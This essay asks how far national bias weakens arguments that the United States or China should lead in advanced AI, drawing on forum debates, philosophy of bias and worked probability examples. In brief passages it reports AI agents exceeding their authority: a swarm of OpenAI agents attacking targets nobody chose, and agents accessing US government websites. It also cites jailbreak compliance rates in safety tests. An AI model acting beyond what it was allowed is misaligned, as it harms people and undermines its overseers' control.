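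Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model leads to military domination, which also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. He also sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control and his assumption, when discussing China, that AI will obey whichever state builds it. Amodei could answer that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which to expect. But the more likely AI is to escape human control, the less either state's goodwill matters.

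According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 began with how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI, and came to focus on China as an "authoritarian" actor. The first sweeping export controls on chips followed in October 2022. This shift in focus could reflect new evidence about China, or the kind of national thinking that the experiments on threat and attachment would predict.

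The Chinese government gives the same kind of reason. In its February 2023 paper *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, the foreign ministry listed American wars, coups and sanctions and accused the United States of trying to monopolize technology. Much of what each government says about the other is true, but a list of one country's wrongs doesn't show whether the other would do better.

### Elections, courts and a free press

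Anthropic writes that the responsibility for shaping AI's rules should rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes". Erich Grunewald made the case more fully in a reply to Tomás B., arguing that voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits could push the US government toward better regulation, or stop someone from using early AGI to seize power. He added that the world would be more likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in the United States than in China, where the Communist Party suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. Another commenter replied that leading laboratories publish little in any country. That may be true of their research, but American journalists and courts can still expose what an American laboratory does.

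These institutions mostly protect citizens, and so do Amodei's proposals. He writes that democracies "normally have safeguards" against turning their armies and intelligence agencies on their own people, and he warns that some of these are eroding. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argues that fully autonomous weapons may be necessary against foreign adversaries, but that nothing justifies using them against Americans, and that the government should ban their domestic use. A foreigner may notice that the strictest rules stop at the American border, though many people would accept the same distinction for tanks. Amodei does propose some protection for everyone. He wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and suggests that large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda should sometimes count as crimes against humanity.

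In late November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI should be "governed by legitimate democratic processes", after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees favored handing decisions to superintelligent AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, answered that no one had voted for the project of building AGI. Americans could at least elect a Congress that stopped the project, but even if American democracy worked perfectly, an Indonesian would depend on how much American voters cared about her.

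Sanyer also argued in the thread that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would undermine the checks and balances that the argument relies on. Thane Ruthenis thought that earlier US administrations might have kept behaving democratically with such power out of sheer bureaucratic inertia, but that the current one was much more willing to push the limits of the law.

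Elections also change governments, and several commenters thought this was the best reason to favor the United States. Afterimage expected someone "much more ethical" to replace Trump within four years. Jackson Wagner noted that Americans could respond during the first years of AGI, while China might never get a chance to change course. This argument supports an American lead that begins after the present administration or outlasts it, and it assumes that the next government will be better.

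### Which country's developers are more careful

The fourth reason does not depend on either government's goodwill. Wagner, who raised it in the thread, asked where to find Chinese equivalents of the safety institutes, independent evaluators and resigning employees in the United States and Britain. Mitchell Porter answered with a May 2024 report from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. Its researchers had counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups. So China had a safety community, though a much less prominent one.

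Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

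An earlier test gave a less clear result. According to the thread, the American company Cisco found that a DeepSeek model failed to block any of a set of harmful prompts, while Meta's model failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's 86%. All three did equally badly on chemical and biological prompts. The gap between Chinese and American models therefore depends on which American company one picks and when. A model that refuses harmful requests can also still be hard to control.

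The American record has also become harder to defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, and writes that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In the same essay, he credits American companies with "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run. American companies might still be more careful than Chinese ones, but showing this now requires evidence about both.

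Governments also matter because they decide how much care to require. In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), but Amodei credits the White House with steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

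Grunewald added that the choice is often between a US lead over China of 6 to 12 months in reaching AGI and a lead of 3 to 6 months, and rarely between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. This affects all four reasons, so someone who supports an export control on chips needs to show both that one government is better than the other and what those few months are worth to a stranger in Jakarta.

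### Advocates who questioned their own position

One commenter told Tomás B. that most people who argue for American AGI are US citizens, or could become citizens. They expect a liberal system to give people like them a say in the future, and expect the United States to treat its allies better than China treats its own. These expectations may explain why the argument persuades them, but they are not impartial reasons, since a farmer in Bolivia who will never get a visa can't expect the same say.

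An Australian supporter of an American lead asked in a forum post whether their support was "just selfish", noting that they had American friends and lived in a culturally similar country. They set aside several common objections to China, arguing that a Communist Party with overwhelming AI would have less to fear from dissidents and might relax its repression, and that AI might make central planning work. They expected average welfare in a Chinese-led future to be fairly high, but still favored the United States because they thought a pluralistic society was more likely to make moral progress and because far more people in the United States work on keeping AI under control.

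The argument about moral progress relies partly on the suspect judgment, because some of its evidence is that the ethical theories the Australian favors, such as utilitarianism, are more popular in the West. Someone who grew up with other theories could use the same test to favor another country. A commenter pointed out that belief in eternal punishment, which the Australian presumably rejects, is also more common in the West. Despite a family history with the Party, this commenter slightly preferred a Chinese-led future. Another commenter replied with survey results in which 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10% to 14% of Americans consistently endorsed extreme punishment that never ends. The researchers had excluded almost two thirds of the original sample, mostly for careless or inconsistent answers, so this direct measurement of values is also open to dispute.

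The Australian's comparison with Taiwan is stronger. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but has elections and far more freedom, which suggests that the problem is the Party's system and not Chinese values. The same argument would also count against an American government that dismantled its own institutions.

Chinese insiders have also argued for their country's leadership. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that China's AI could not remain a follower forever, and that China should contribute to technology as it grows richer instead of free-riding. Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2011 that the country showing more "humane authority" would win the competition between China and the United States. In his view, China would have to earn this authority, partly by setting a better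 example at home. Yan was not writing about AI, but he addressed the question of goodwill, which Altman did not.

### What an extraterrestrial would conclude

The American journalist Robert Wright tried to remove nationality from the comparison in his newsletter, Nonzero, in February 2026. He granted for the sake of argument that China's autocracy makes a Chinese lead worrying, then asked which country an extraterrestrial who had watched Earth for 50 years would expect to do more damage with a technology that gave that country control of the planet.

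Wright's evidence was each country's use of force abroad. He counted American violations of the UN Charter in Grenada (1983), Panama (1989), Serbia (1999), Iraq (2003 and 2020), Iran (2025) and Venezuela (2026), and left out legally debatable cases such as Libya. Within weeks of his writing, the United States was at war with Iran again. China, he wrote, had not attacked a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He suggested that Americans seldom judge countries by this standard because it doesn't flatter their own.

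One reply is that China had fewer chances to use force without serious consequences. Suppose that each country attacks in 10% of such cases. If China had five chances, there would be a 59% probability that it attacked nobody (0.9 to the fifth power), so its record would hardly distinguish it from the United States. With 20 chances, the probability falls to 12%, and the record would be some evidence that China is more restrained. China has been far stronger than several of its neighbors for decades, including Laos, Nepal and Mongolia, so the number of chances may not be small. But attacking those countries would have gained China little that it couldn't get through trade and pressure.

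Wright's count also treats very different acts alike. NATO bombed Serbia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, and the invasion of Iraq led to the deaths of hundreds of thousands of people, but each counts as one violation. The count leaves out China's repression in Xinjiang and Tibet, because the ban on attacking other states doesn't cover what a state does inside its own borders. It also leaves out a 1988 clash in which Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese while taking a reef in the Spratly Islands. An extraterrestrial would presumably ask how each government treats people too weak to resist it, and both governments have bad records on that. If one state gained a commanding lead in AI, nearly everyone on Earth would be too weak to resist it.

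## How much a citizen's favorable verdict on their own country should count

A critic can tell any of these advocates, American or Chinese, "You only think so because it's your country." The critic may mean that the advocate's belief is false, or only that the advocate's opinion gives other people little reason to share it.

Someone who concludes that a belief is false because of where it came from commits the *genetic fallacy*. A child who believes that Paris is the capital of France because she dreamed it is still right. A *debunking argument* has a more modest conclusion, that a belief is unjustified because its cause has little to do with its truth. The child's belief is unjustified because she could as easily have dreamed of Lyon. Evidence of a national self-serving bias can support a debunking argument against an American who thinks the United States is kinder than China, but it can't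 show that her belief is false.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Such a departure needn't be anyone's fault. Kelly thinks the word has a neutral sense, as when we call a coin biased, alongside the sense we use to criticize people. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker rejects this distinction. Whoever is right, a citizen who overrates her country out of vanity needs the same correction as one who overrates it equally because of her schoolbooks.

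### What one verdict is worth

Suppose someone thinks two states, A and B, are equally likely to be the more benevolent, and then hears a citizen of A say that A is. She should multiply her odds that A is more benevolent by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the citizen would say this if A is more benevolent, divided by the probability that the citizen would say it if B is.

The figures below, invented for illustration, describe two groups of citizens of A. The groups are equally good at recognizing their country's benevolence when it is real, but one is better at noticing when it is absent.

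| | Mildly biased citizens | Strongly biased citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Favor A when A is more benevolent | 90% | 90% |
| Favor A when B is more benevolent | 20% | 70% |
| Probability that A is better, after a favorable verdict | 82% | 56% |
| Probability that A is better, after an unfavorable verdict | 11% | 25% |

A favorable verdict from a mildly biased citizen has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises even odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. A strongly biased citizen would probably praise her country even if it didn't deserve it, so her verdict has a ratio of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and raises the probability from 50% to 56%.

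A strongly biased citizen's criticism of her own country, A, is much stronger evidence than her praise. Such citizens favor the other country, B, 10% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better. With that ratio of 1/3, her criticism would lower a listener's probability that A is better from 50% to 25%, while her praise would raise it by only 6 points.

The citizen's bias doesn't weaken the listener's other evidence. She might already think it 80% likely that A is better because she has studied both countries' treaties and wars. If she took the citizen to be mildly biased, the praise would raise this to 95%. If she then learned that the citizen was strongly biased, she should drop to 84%, but not below her original 80%.

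Nobody has measured the real percentages, since researchers would first have to know which states are more benevolent. In the 2008 poll on the morality of foreign policy, only a minority rated their own country above average, so 70% may be too high for most comparisons. It may be closer for comparisons between rivals, where the bias in that poll seemed much larger.

### Why a thousand citizens add little to one

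If strongly biased citizens made their mistakes independently, a listener could make up for the bias by asking more people. Ten favorable verdicts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.29, would multiply to a ratio of about 12 and raise an even chance that A was better to about 93%. A thousand would make it practically certain.

But compatriots read the same schoolbooks and follow much the same news, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, whatever persuades one citizen persuades them all. The thousand citizens then all favor A together, with a probability of 90% if A is better and 70% if it isn't. Those are the same probabilities as for one citizen, so the listener should still be only 56% confident that A is better.

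Real citizens share only part of their error. Suppose each citizen's estimate of her country's goodwill is off by an error that all citizens share, plus an independent error of her own that is typically just as large. Averaging a thousand estimates cancels nearly all of the personal errors but none of the shared one, so the result is only about as accurate as the average of two equally error-prone people whose errors are independent.

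The website Read the Sequences illustrates systematic error with an urn in which the white balls are heavier and sink. Someone who draws from the top will underestimate how many white balls there are, and drawing more from the top won't necessarily help. Drawing from another part of the urn would help more. Similarly, ten people from ten countries could be a better guide to a state's goodwill than a thousand of its citizens, provided the ten don't all get their news from the same few agencies.

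### Keller's case against patriotic judgment

In *Patriotism as bad faith* (2005), the philosopher Simon Keller argues that patriotism itself distorts people's judgment of their country. Keller says people can love a friend while thinking rather poorly of him, but a patriot can't love her country that way, because she believes it deserves her loyalty for its virtues, such as freedom or generosity.

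Yet she is loyal because the country is hers, not because of those virtues. If they were the reason, she would switch her loyalty to a neighboring country as soon as it turned out to have more of them. Her loyalty gives her a motive to find virtues in her country whatever the evidence. She can't admit this motive and remain a patriot, so she hides it from herself. Keller calls this self-deception "bad faith", a term from Jean-Paul Sartre, and considers it a vice.

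In a later book chapter, *Against patriotism*, Keller describes watching his football team, Geelong. When a decision goes against Geelong, he usually believes the umpire is wrong, although the umpire is next to the play and he is far away in the stands. In an interview, *The trouble with patriotism* (Sardoč and Keller, 2023), he suggests that patriots do something similar with history. They imagine that their country has a true character, which is good, and so they regard its crimes as untypical, justified or outweighed. For example, an American might think of the Marshall Plan as the real America and the invasion of Iraq as a lapse. She would need some basis other than loyalty for deciding which was typical.

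Philosophers have replied that patriots need not think so well of their countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) suggests that a patriot could be loyal because the country is her home, or because she believes it can do better. *Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (Callan, 2011) separates love of a state from love of a community. Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the regime imprisoned and tortured, consoled herself that she would still have Iran, by which she meant a people and its poetry rather than its government. Callan argues that a patriot like her needs no flattering beliefs about the present, only a reasonable hope that her people can build just institutions.

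These replies may justify patriotism, but they don't show that one's own state would treat foreigners better than its rival would, which someone arguing for a national AI lead needs to show. Ghahramani's love of Iran, for example, gave her no reason to want the Iranian state to lead in anything.

Even Keller concedes that patriotism could be useful, a point William Galston takes up in *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (Cato Unbound, 2008). Galston argues that if people need governments for their security, the traits that help governments provide it are virtues. But a belief can be useful to a country without being true, so this doesn't help the advocate either.

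Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, disputes Keller's claim that bad faith is unavoidable for patriots. Her example is the American poet Anthony Hecht, who fought in the Second World War. He saw men of his company machine-gun German women and children who were carrying white flags, then heard the men make excuses. Hecht lost every trace of his patriotism. He had been willing to die for his country, so he was presumably a real patriot, but he followed the evidence. Costa says that if Keller answered that Hecht must have had a hidden tendency to deceive himself, no evidence could refute Keller's theory.

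Costa also points out that fitting awkward facts into existing beliefs is normal, even in science. It becomes bad faith when someone does it almost regardless of the facts. An advocate can therefore test herself by writing down what her country would have to do for her to stop calling it the kinder of the two, then checking later whether it has done so.

An impartialist can claim to be free of Keller's problem, because she would switch sides if the rival proved kinder. If that's true, her view of which state should lead doesn't depend on loyalty. But if she also loves her country, she still has a motive to avoid discovering that she should switch. Keller's argument doesn't establish how far this motive distorts her judgment, because it rests on reflection about what patriotism is, not on measurement.

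### When to trust one's own verdict less

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. Philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, and was disturbed that he might do so because of where he had studied. An American who favors an American AI lead has a similar worry if she suspects she would favor a Chinese lead had she grown up in Chengdu.

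Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that discovering that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief can't always be a reason to doubt it, because such factors have influenced nearly everything we believe. The discovery is a reason for doubt only if it gives us good reason to think we are mistaken, independent of the belief in question and the arguments for it.

Vavova imagines someone who reads data on pet therapy during an experiment and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that they used hidden images to push half the participants toward that conclusion. She can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so I must have been in the lucky half." An American likewise can't answer evidence of national bias by saying, "The United States really is kinder, so Americans were lucky in their upbringing."

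A citizen may, however, appeal to differences that don't assume her conclusion. Vavova suggests that Cohen could have kept his confidence if he had known that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that their students followed them blindly, while Oxford's were dull. An American can point out that her newspapers are free to report her government's crimes and that Chinese newspapers are not. This is a good reason to trust her verdict more than a Chinese citizen's, but not more than a German's.

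Some philosophers consider a stricter rule, under which people must lower their confidence unless they have independent proof that they are reliable. Vavova rejects it because a skeptic could use it against every belief at once. So a citizen can trust her view of her country without first proving that she is unbiased, but she has to respond to specific evidence that people like her get this question wrong.

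How a citizen should correct her verdict on her own country depends on the direction and size of the error. In *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2003), Adam Elga discusses a case where the direction is clear, since most people overrate their own abilities and prospects. He argues that anyone who learns this should lower their opinion of themselves, and he considers three excuses for not doing so, each of which a citizen could also make for her country.

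An American might object that the evidence is only about Americans in general. Elga would answer with the case of a pilot who learns mid-flight that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot should assume the plane is lower than its altimeter shows, even without knowing anything else about that altimeter.

She might say instead that people only seem biased because they use different standards. A cautious driver may judge driving by caution and a fast driver by decisiveness, and citizens can likewise pick the measure of foreign aid that makes their country look good. Elga grants that this explains part of the pattern. But people also overrate themselves when the standard is fixed, as when they predict how quickly they will recover from an illness.

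Her last excuse might be that she isn't like the people in the studies. Elga rejects this excuse for self-ratings because researchers have found the bias in many groups, including managers and college professors. It is a better excuse when she is rating her country, because the evidence there is patchier. An American Democrat in 2026 could point out that Democrats rated their country's regard for other nations slightly below the foreign median. An impartialist who thinks her moral outlook protects her from the bias has no such figures, because the studies of national bias haven't tested impartialists separately.

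Elga admits that reading about the bias changed his opinion of himself only while he was thinking about it. He went back to overrating himself as soon as he had to make dinner or write a paper. An analyst may agree at a seminar that Americans overrate their goodwill, then write the next day's memo on AI policy as confidently as before. That would do more harm than overrating oneself in private, since other people may act on the memo.

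### Dismissing other people as biased

People also use evidence of bias to reject what others tell them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), Nathan Ballantyne examines when this is reasonable, using an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you find out he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own opinion of the music, because parents tend to favor their children.

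Ballantyne adds that you should hesitate if the father is a professional contest judge with special training in avoiding favoritism. Before calling someone biased, you need to know that something tends to bias people, that it applies to this person, and that you have looked properly for anything that might offset it. A critic can easily establish that an advocate is American, but may not have asked whether she has spent ten years investigating American air strikes. Ballantyne doubts that people usually look for such things, because they expect those who disagree with them to be biased.

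Disagreement alone does not show that the other side is biased. If it did, people could dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including experts who know far more than they do. People's confidence that they are unbiased doesn't show that the bias is on the other side either, because the bias blind spot leads people to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. And an American who dismisses a Chinese advocate merely for being Chinese gives the advocate the same reason to dismiss her.

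Kelly explains that accusations of bias rarely settle anything because our views about who is biased on a subject depend on our views about the subject itself. Someone who already thinks the United States is kinder than China will tend to hear an American's praise of the United States as accurate and a Chinese person's praise of China as propaganda.

### Reasons that anyone can check

A biased judge can still give good reasons. If a father judging his son's music competition claims that a rival skipped a page of the score, you can check the recording if there is one. Similarly, anyone can check Anthropic's claim that few top Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluation results. Bias is a reason to give an advocate's verdict less weight, but not to doubt facts that others have confirmed. Someone who has weighed all of the advocate's evidence herself would learn nothing more from the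 verdict.

But bias can still affect which facts a listener hears. Ballantyne notes that a wise juror expects a lawyer to call experts who help the lawyer's side, and may discount their testimony without suspecting any of them of bias. An advocate could present ten true facts about Chinese repression and none about American wars. Checking those ten facts won't reveal the omission, so the listener should also look at the facts an opponent would cite.

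No listener can check a forecast of how a government would use a commanding AI lead. The advocate has to rely on her own judgment, so the discount for bias matters most for this kind of claim.

### Biased critics

Critics have biases too, so criticism of one's own country isn't always stronger evidence than praise. A verdict is more informative when it is harder to predict from the speaker's loyalties. Suppose that citizens of country A who despise its current president favor country B 80% of the time when B is better and 60% of the time when A is better. If the two countries were equally likely to be better beforehand, these citizens' criticism lowers the chance that A is better only from 50% to 43%, while their praise, which is rarer, raises it to 67%.

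A foreigner's opinion of a country is also more informative when it goes against what we would expect from the two countries' relations, such as a Filipino's praise of China or a Pakistani's criticism of it.

### Correcting too much

People who learn that a source is unreliable often conclude that it is wrong. Across five studies in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, Vaz and Mata (2022) found that people tend to treat an ignorant person's answer to a two-option question as an error, although it has a 50% chance of being right. Someone could make the same mistake by taking a strongly biased American's praise of the United States as a sign that China is kinder. In the invented example, the praise still slightly raised the probability that the United States is kinder, from 50% to 56%.

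In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), Egan and Elga distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. A hiker should ignore a compass that points in random directions, but could navigate with one that always points south. Americans' praise would count against their country only if they were more likely to give it when it was undeserved than when it was deserved, and no study has found that.

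People can also overcorrect by assuming too much bias. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people expected others to be more biased than those others actually were. An American who already judges her country more harshly than most foreigners do would make a similar mistake if she lowered her opinion of it further to correct for patriotism.

### Correcting oneself

The bias blind spot is the most serious problem for anyone who tries to correct her own verdict, because she must use the judgment that may be at fault. Ballantyne compares her to a pilot at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. In *Lucky to Be Rational*, Elga describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. She should become much less confident in her calculation, however sound it looks to her.

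The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues tested the effect of low air pressure on themselves in a steel chamber. In one session, onlookers saw that the two men inside had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they raised the pressure. In their notes from that moment, the men complained indignantly about whoever had turned the tap.

A citizen has no instrument that measures any national bias in her own thinking. Psychologists often advise people to argue against their first judgment, but Ballantyne reports that the more people try this, the more they may convince themselves that they were right. He finds a better model in recusal, in which journal editors and judges step aside from cases where they have a stake. A government that wanted an honest comparison of its goodwill with a rival's could ask a panel from several countries with different loyalties. The panel members would have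 biases too, but they would be less likely to share the same one.

Governments can also reduce the bias at its source. *Just patriotism* (2011), a qualified defense of love of country, recommends stronger protection for dissent and a school curriculum that politicians can't easily control. Such reforms could shrink the error that citizens share, which polling more of them would not remove.

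## Which versions of the case for a lead survive the bias

An advocate can accept that her own judgment of her country deserves little weight and still have a good case for its lead, but she needs evidence that doesn't depend on what she or her compatriots think. How much she can find depends on why she thinks her country would use a lead better than its rival would. Advocates of an American or a Chinese lead mostly appeal to their state's goodwill, its institutions, the rival's faults, or the care their own developers take over safety.

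### Goodwill

National bias most weakens the claim that a government wishes foreigners well, because the insider's impression is often the main evidence for it. Mateusz, who writes on LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the usual American version the "beneficial US hegemony thesis": other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be first to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz observes that advocates usually leave this thesis in the background and don't say for whom it would be good. When pressed, they say it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or for humans in general. What is good for American values may also be good for a farmer in Bolivia, but that needs an argument. An American who moves from one to the other without noticing has assumed premise 3.

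An American could judge her government's goodwill by its record toward people who could neither resist nor repay it, instead of by her own impression. To keep national bias out of the choice of measures, someone from a third country could pick them before anyone looks up the figures. The American record is mixed. Until the cuts of 2025, the United States gave more aid in total than any other developed country, but since 1979 it has also used force abroad far more often than China has. Someone with no feelings about either country who knew only this record would probably not be confident that American goodwill was greater.

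### Institutions

Outsiders can check whether a country has fair elections, independent courts and a free press. Freedom House, an American organization, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 for 2024 and China 9. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at a Swedish university, also rates the United States far above China.

These indices rely on experts, who may also favor their own countries. The political scientists Bush and Platas put Freedom House's questions to 118 experts on Uganda. The Ugandans scored their country about 11 points higher than the foreigners did, although both groups were fairly critical. Among nearly 2,300 V-Dem raters, Bush and Platas found that nationals gave scores for overall democracy about 7 points higher than foreigners did, but the gap vanished when they compared raters of the same country. Much of it probably arose because V-Dem relies most heavily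 on nationals in Europe, where countries are more democratic.

On more detailed questions, nationals and foreigners did rate the same country differently. Nationals were more favorable on 43 of 71 indicators and harsher on 14. The table shows the results for the three institutions that advocates of an American lead mention most.

| Institution | Indicators | Nationals more favorable | Nationals harsher | No clear difference |
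|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Courts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Media | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

So a case for a lead based on the free press relies less on insiders' flattering ratings than one based on elections. In rich countries, nationals also tended to rate their own country more generously than foreigners did, while in poor countries they were slightly harsher. This gives some reason to suspect that American raters are generous to the United States.

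Critics also accuse Freedom House of favoring America's friends. Royce (2026), in *Freedom House Ratings' Distortion by US Attitude*, estimates that American attitudes toward a state affect its rating about half as strongly as its actual political system does. The article appeared in a Russian journal, so it may have a national bias of its own, but comparisons with other indices have also found a strong slant before 1988 and a weaker, less consistent one since. Even so, the slant is far too small to explain the 75-point gap between the United States and China. An advocate can safely say that American institutions constrain their government more at home than Chinese institutions do.

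Research is divided on whether those institutions restrain a government abroad, which is what matters to a foreigner. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant*, studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found little support for the idea that democracies kill fewer civilians. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians. One possible reason is that leaders who face voters want to end a long war quickly and with few losses of their own, and may bomb enemy cities to do so. A few wars, above all the Second World War, probably account for much of the result, but Downes did not find democracies killing fewer civilians in recent wars either.

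Bales and Mutschler make the opposite case in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*. They argue that elections, courts and open media make civilian deaths politically costly, so democracies use accurate weapons with more restraint. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched over 25,000 air raids on Yemen between 2015 and 2022, and more than a third hit civilian sites. When the same two air forces flew against Islamic State in Syria under American targeting rules, they kept more closely to military targets. The comparison is useful because the pilots came from the same countries, though the wars were different. Bales and Mutschler admit that Israel's war in Gaza shows that democracies can also cause immense harm to civilians. They think restraint weakens as a democracy's checks erode, and see this happening in the United States now.

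Democracies have also tended to abuse prisoners of war less severely, with notable exceptions. The press may help some foreigners more than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* explains that news of foreign civilian deaths can lead Americans to call for an end to a war, but can also rally them behind military action to protect the victims.

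The argument from institutions therefore survives the bias as a claim about how a state governs itself, but only partly as a claim about how it treats foreigners. A commanding AI lead might weaken the argument further, because voters would have less reason to pay attention to wars if their government could win them without risking its own soldiers.

### The comparison with a rival

An advocate can admit her country's faults and still argue that the rival would be worse. National bias can affect both halves of this comparison, since she may rate her own country too high and the rival too low.

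Suppose Americans score the United States 7 out of 10 for goodwill and China 3, and research shows that they overrate their own country by 1.5 points and underrate China by 1. The corrected scores are 5.5 and 4, so the United States still comes first. The order would reverse only if the two corrections added up to more than 4 points, the original gap.

| Correction to the United States | Correction to China | Corrected scores | Result |
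|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 down | 1 up | 5.5 to 4 | Order survives |
| 2 down | 2 up | 5 to 5 | Tie |
| 2.5 down | 2 up | 4.5 to 5 | Order reverses |
| None | 4.5 up | 7 to 7.5 | Order reverses |

If the best estimate of the total correction is 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.5, there is about a 16% chance that the true figure is above 4, which would make China the kinder of the two countries. Even if China is still the less kind, the estimated gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.5. If a race between them did as much harm as losing 2 points of goodwill, racing would have seemed worthwhile before the correction but not after it.

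The corrections must also fit how the other side scores the two countries. Suppose Chinese people score China 7 and the United States 3. Adding their 4-point gap to the Americans' gap gives a combined bias of 8 points. If Americans account for 2.5 of those points, Chinese people must account for 5.5. An American who accepts only a small correction for herself therefore needs a reason to think Chinese people are more than twice as biased. Press freedom is such a reason, but she can't use it to work out how much more biased they are.

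Polls suggest that the correction can be large. If foreign opinion is the standard, the lead Americans give the US over China on trust to regulate AI shrinks by about two thirds but survives. The lead they give the US in the 2008 poll on the morality of foreign policy disappears.

### Care about safety

Whether American companies handle dangerous AI more carefully than Chinese ones is a question of competence. National pride can affect the answer, but a test of whether a model helps with a bioweapon gives the same result whoever reads it. Bias is more likely to enter when people design the tests and choose what to count. The tests in which a DeepSeek model did much worse than American models came from a US government body. A team from a third country could run the same tests on both countries' models.

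The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the summer 2025 edition, its reviewers failed both Chinese companies they graded, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, while the best American company received a C+. The institute warned that its grades depended partly on self-regulation and publishing information, which are less common in China, where the government already regulates advanced AI. So a measure can favor one country even if no reviewer intends it to.

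American regulation has its own gaps. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the "morally binding" accord that President Trump and the AI companies signed in September leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. Görgen also writes that OpenAI had just confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

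That incident counts against American carefulness, but public knowledge of it is evidence of American openness. Suppose that outsiders hear about 80% of serious incidents at American laboratories and 20% of those at Chinese ones. Four known American incidents and one known Chinese incident would then suggest that five of each actually occurred. These percentages are invented, but anyone comparing the two countries' safety records has to estimate the real ones.

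This reason for a national lead depends least on an insider's feelings about her country. It also supports a narrower conclusion, because a state that keeps its AI under control may still use it to mistreat foreigners.

### Asking outsiders instead

Foreign opinion is an imperfect guide for an advocate who distrusts her own judgment. People in other countries have alliances, trade and border disputes of their own, and their opinions change quickly. An impartial advocate who followed the median of foreign opinion would have favored the United States in 2023 and China in 2026, though neither country's institutions changed nearly as much as its ratings did.

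Outsiders can judge how a state has treated them better than they can predict how it would treat everyone if it had a commanding lead. A Kenyan can say whether American health programs reached her district or whether a Chinese loan left her country in trouble. If researchers collected such answers over twenty years and weighted countries by population, a single war or president would affect the results much less.

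Some governments offer themselves as neutral judges. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British prime minister has presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. Here too a country is judging itself, and Britain is a close American ally. Its claim has a little outside support, since foreigners in the 2008 poll rated British foreign policy above that of the other four powers, but Chinese officials may not find that reassuring.

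### A state too sure of its own goodwill

National bias makes an insider's testimony about her state's goodwill less reliable, and it may also change how the state behaves. A government that is certain it means well sees less reason to accept inspections, treaties or foreign courts. If it is too certain, it will reject limits that it needs.

Suppose that a leading state often wants to use its AI in ways that affect foreigners. Each use either brings them 4 units of benefit or does them 10 units of harm. An international panel could review every proposal. It would stop all the harmful ones, but the delay would cost 2 units on each good one. If *q* is the share of proposals that are harmful, review does more good than harm when

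10*q* > 2(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* is above one sixth, or about 17%.

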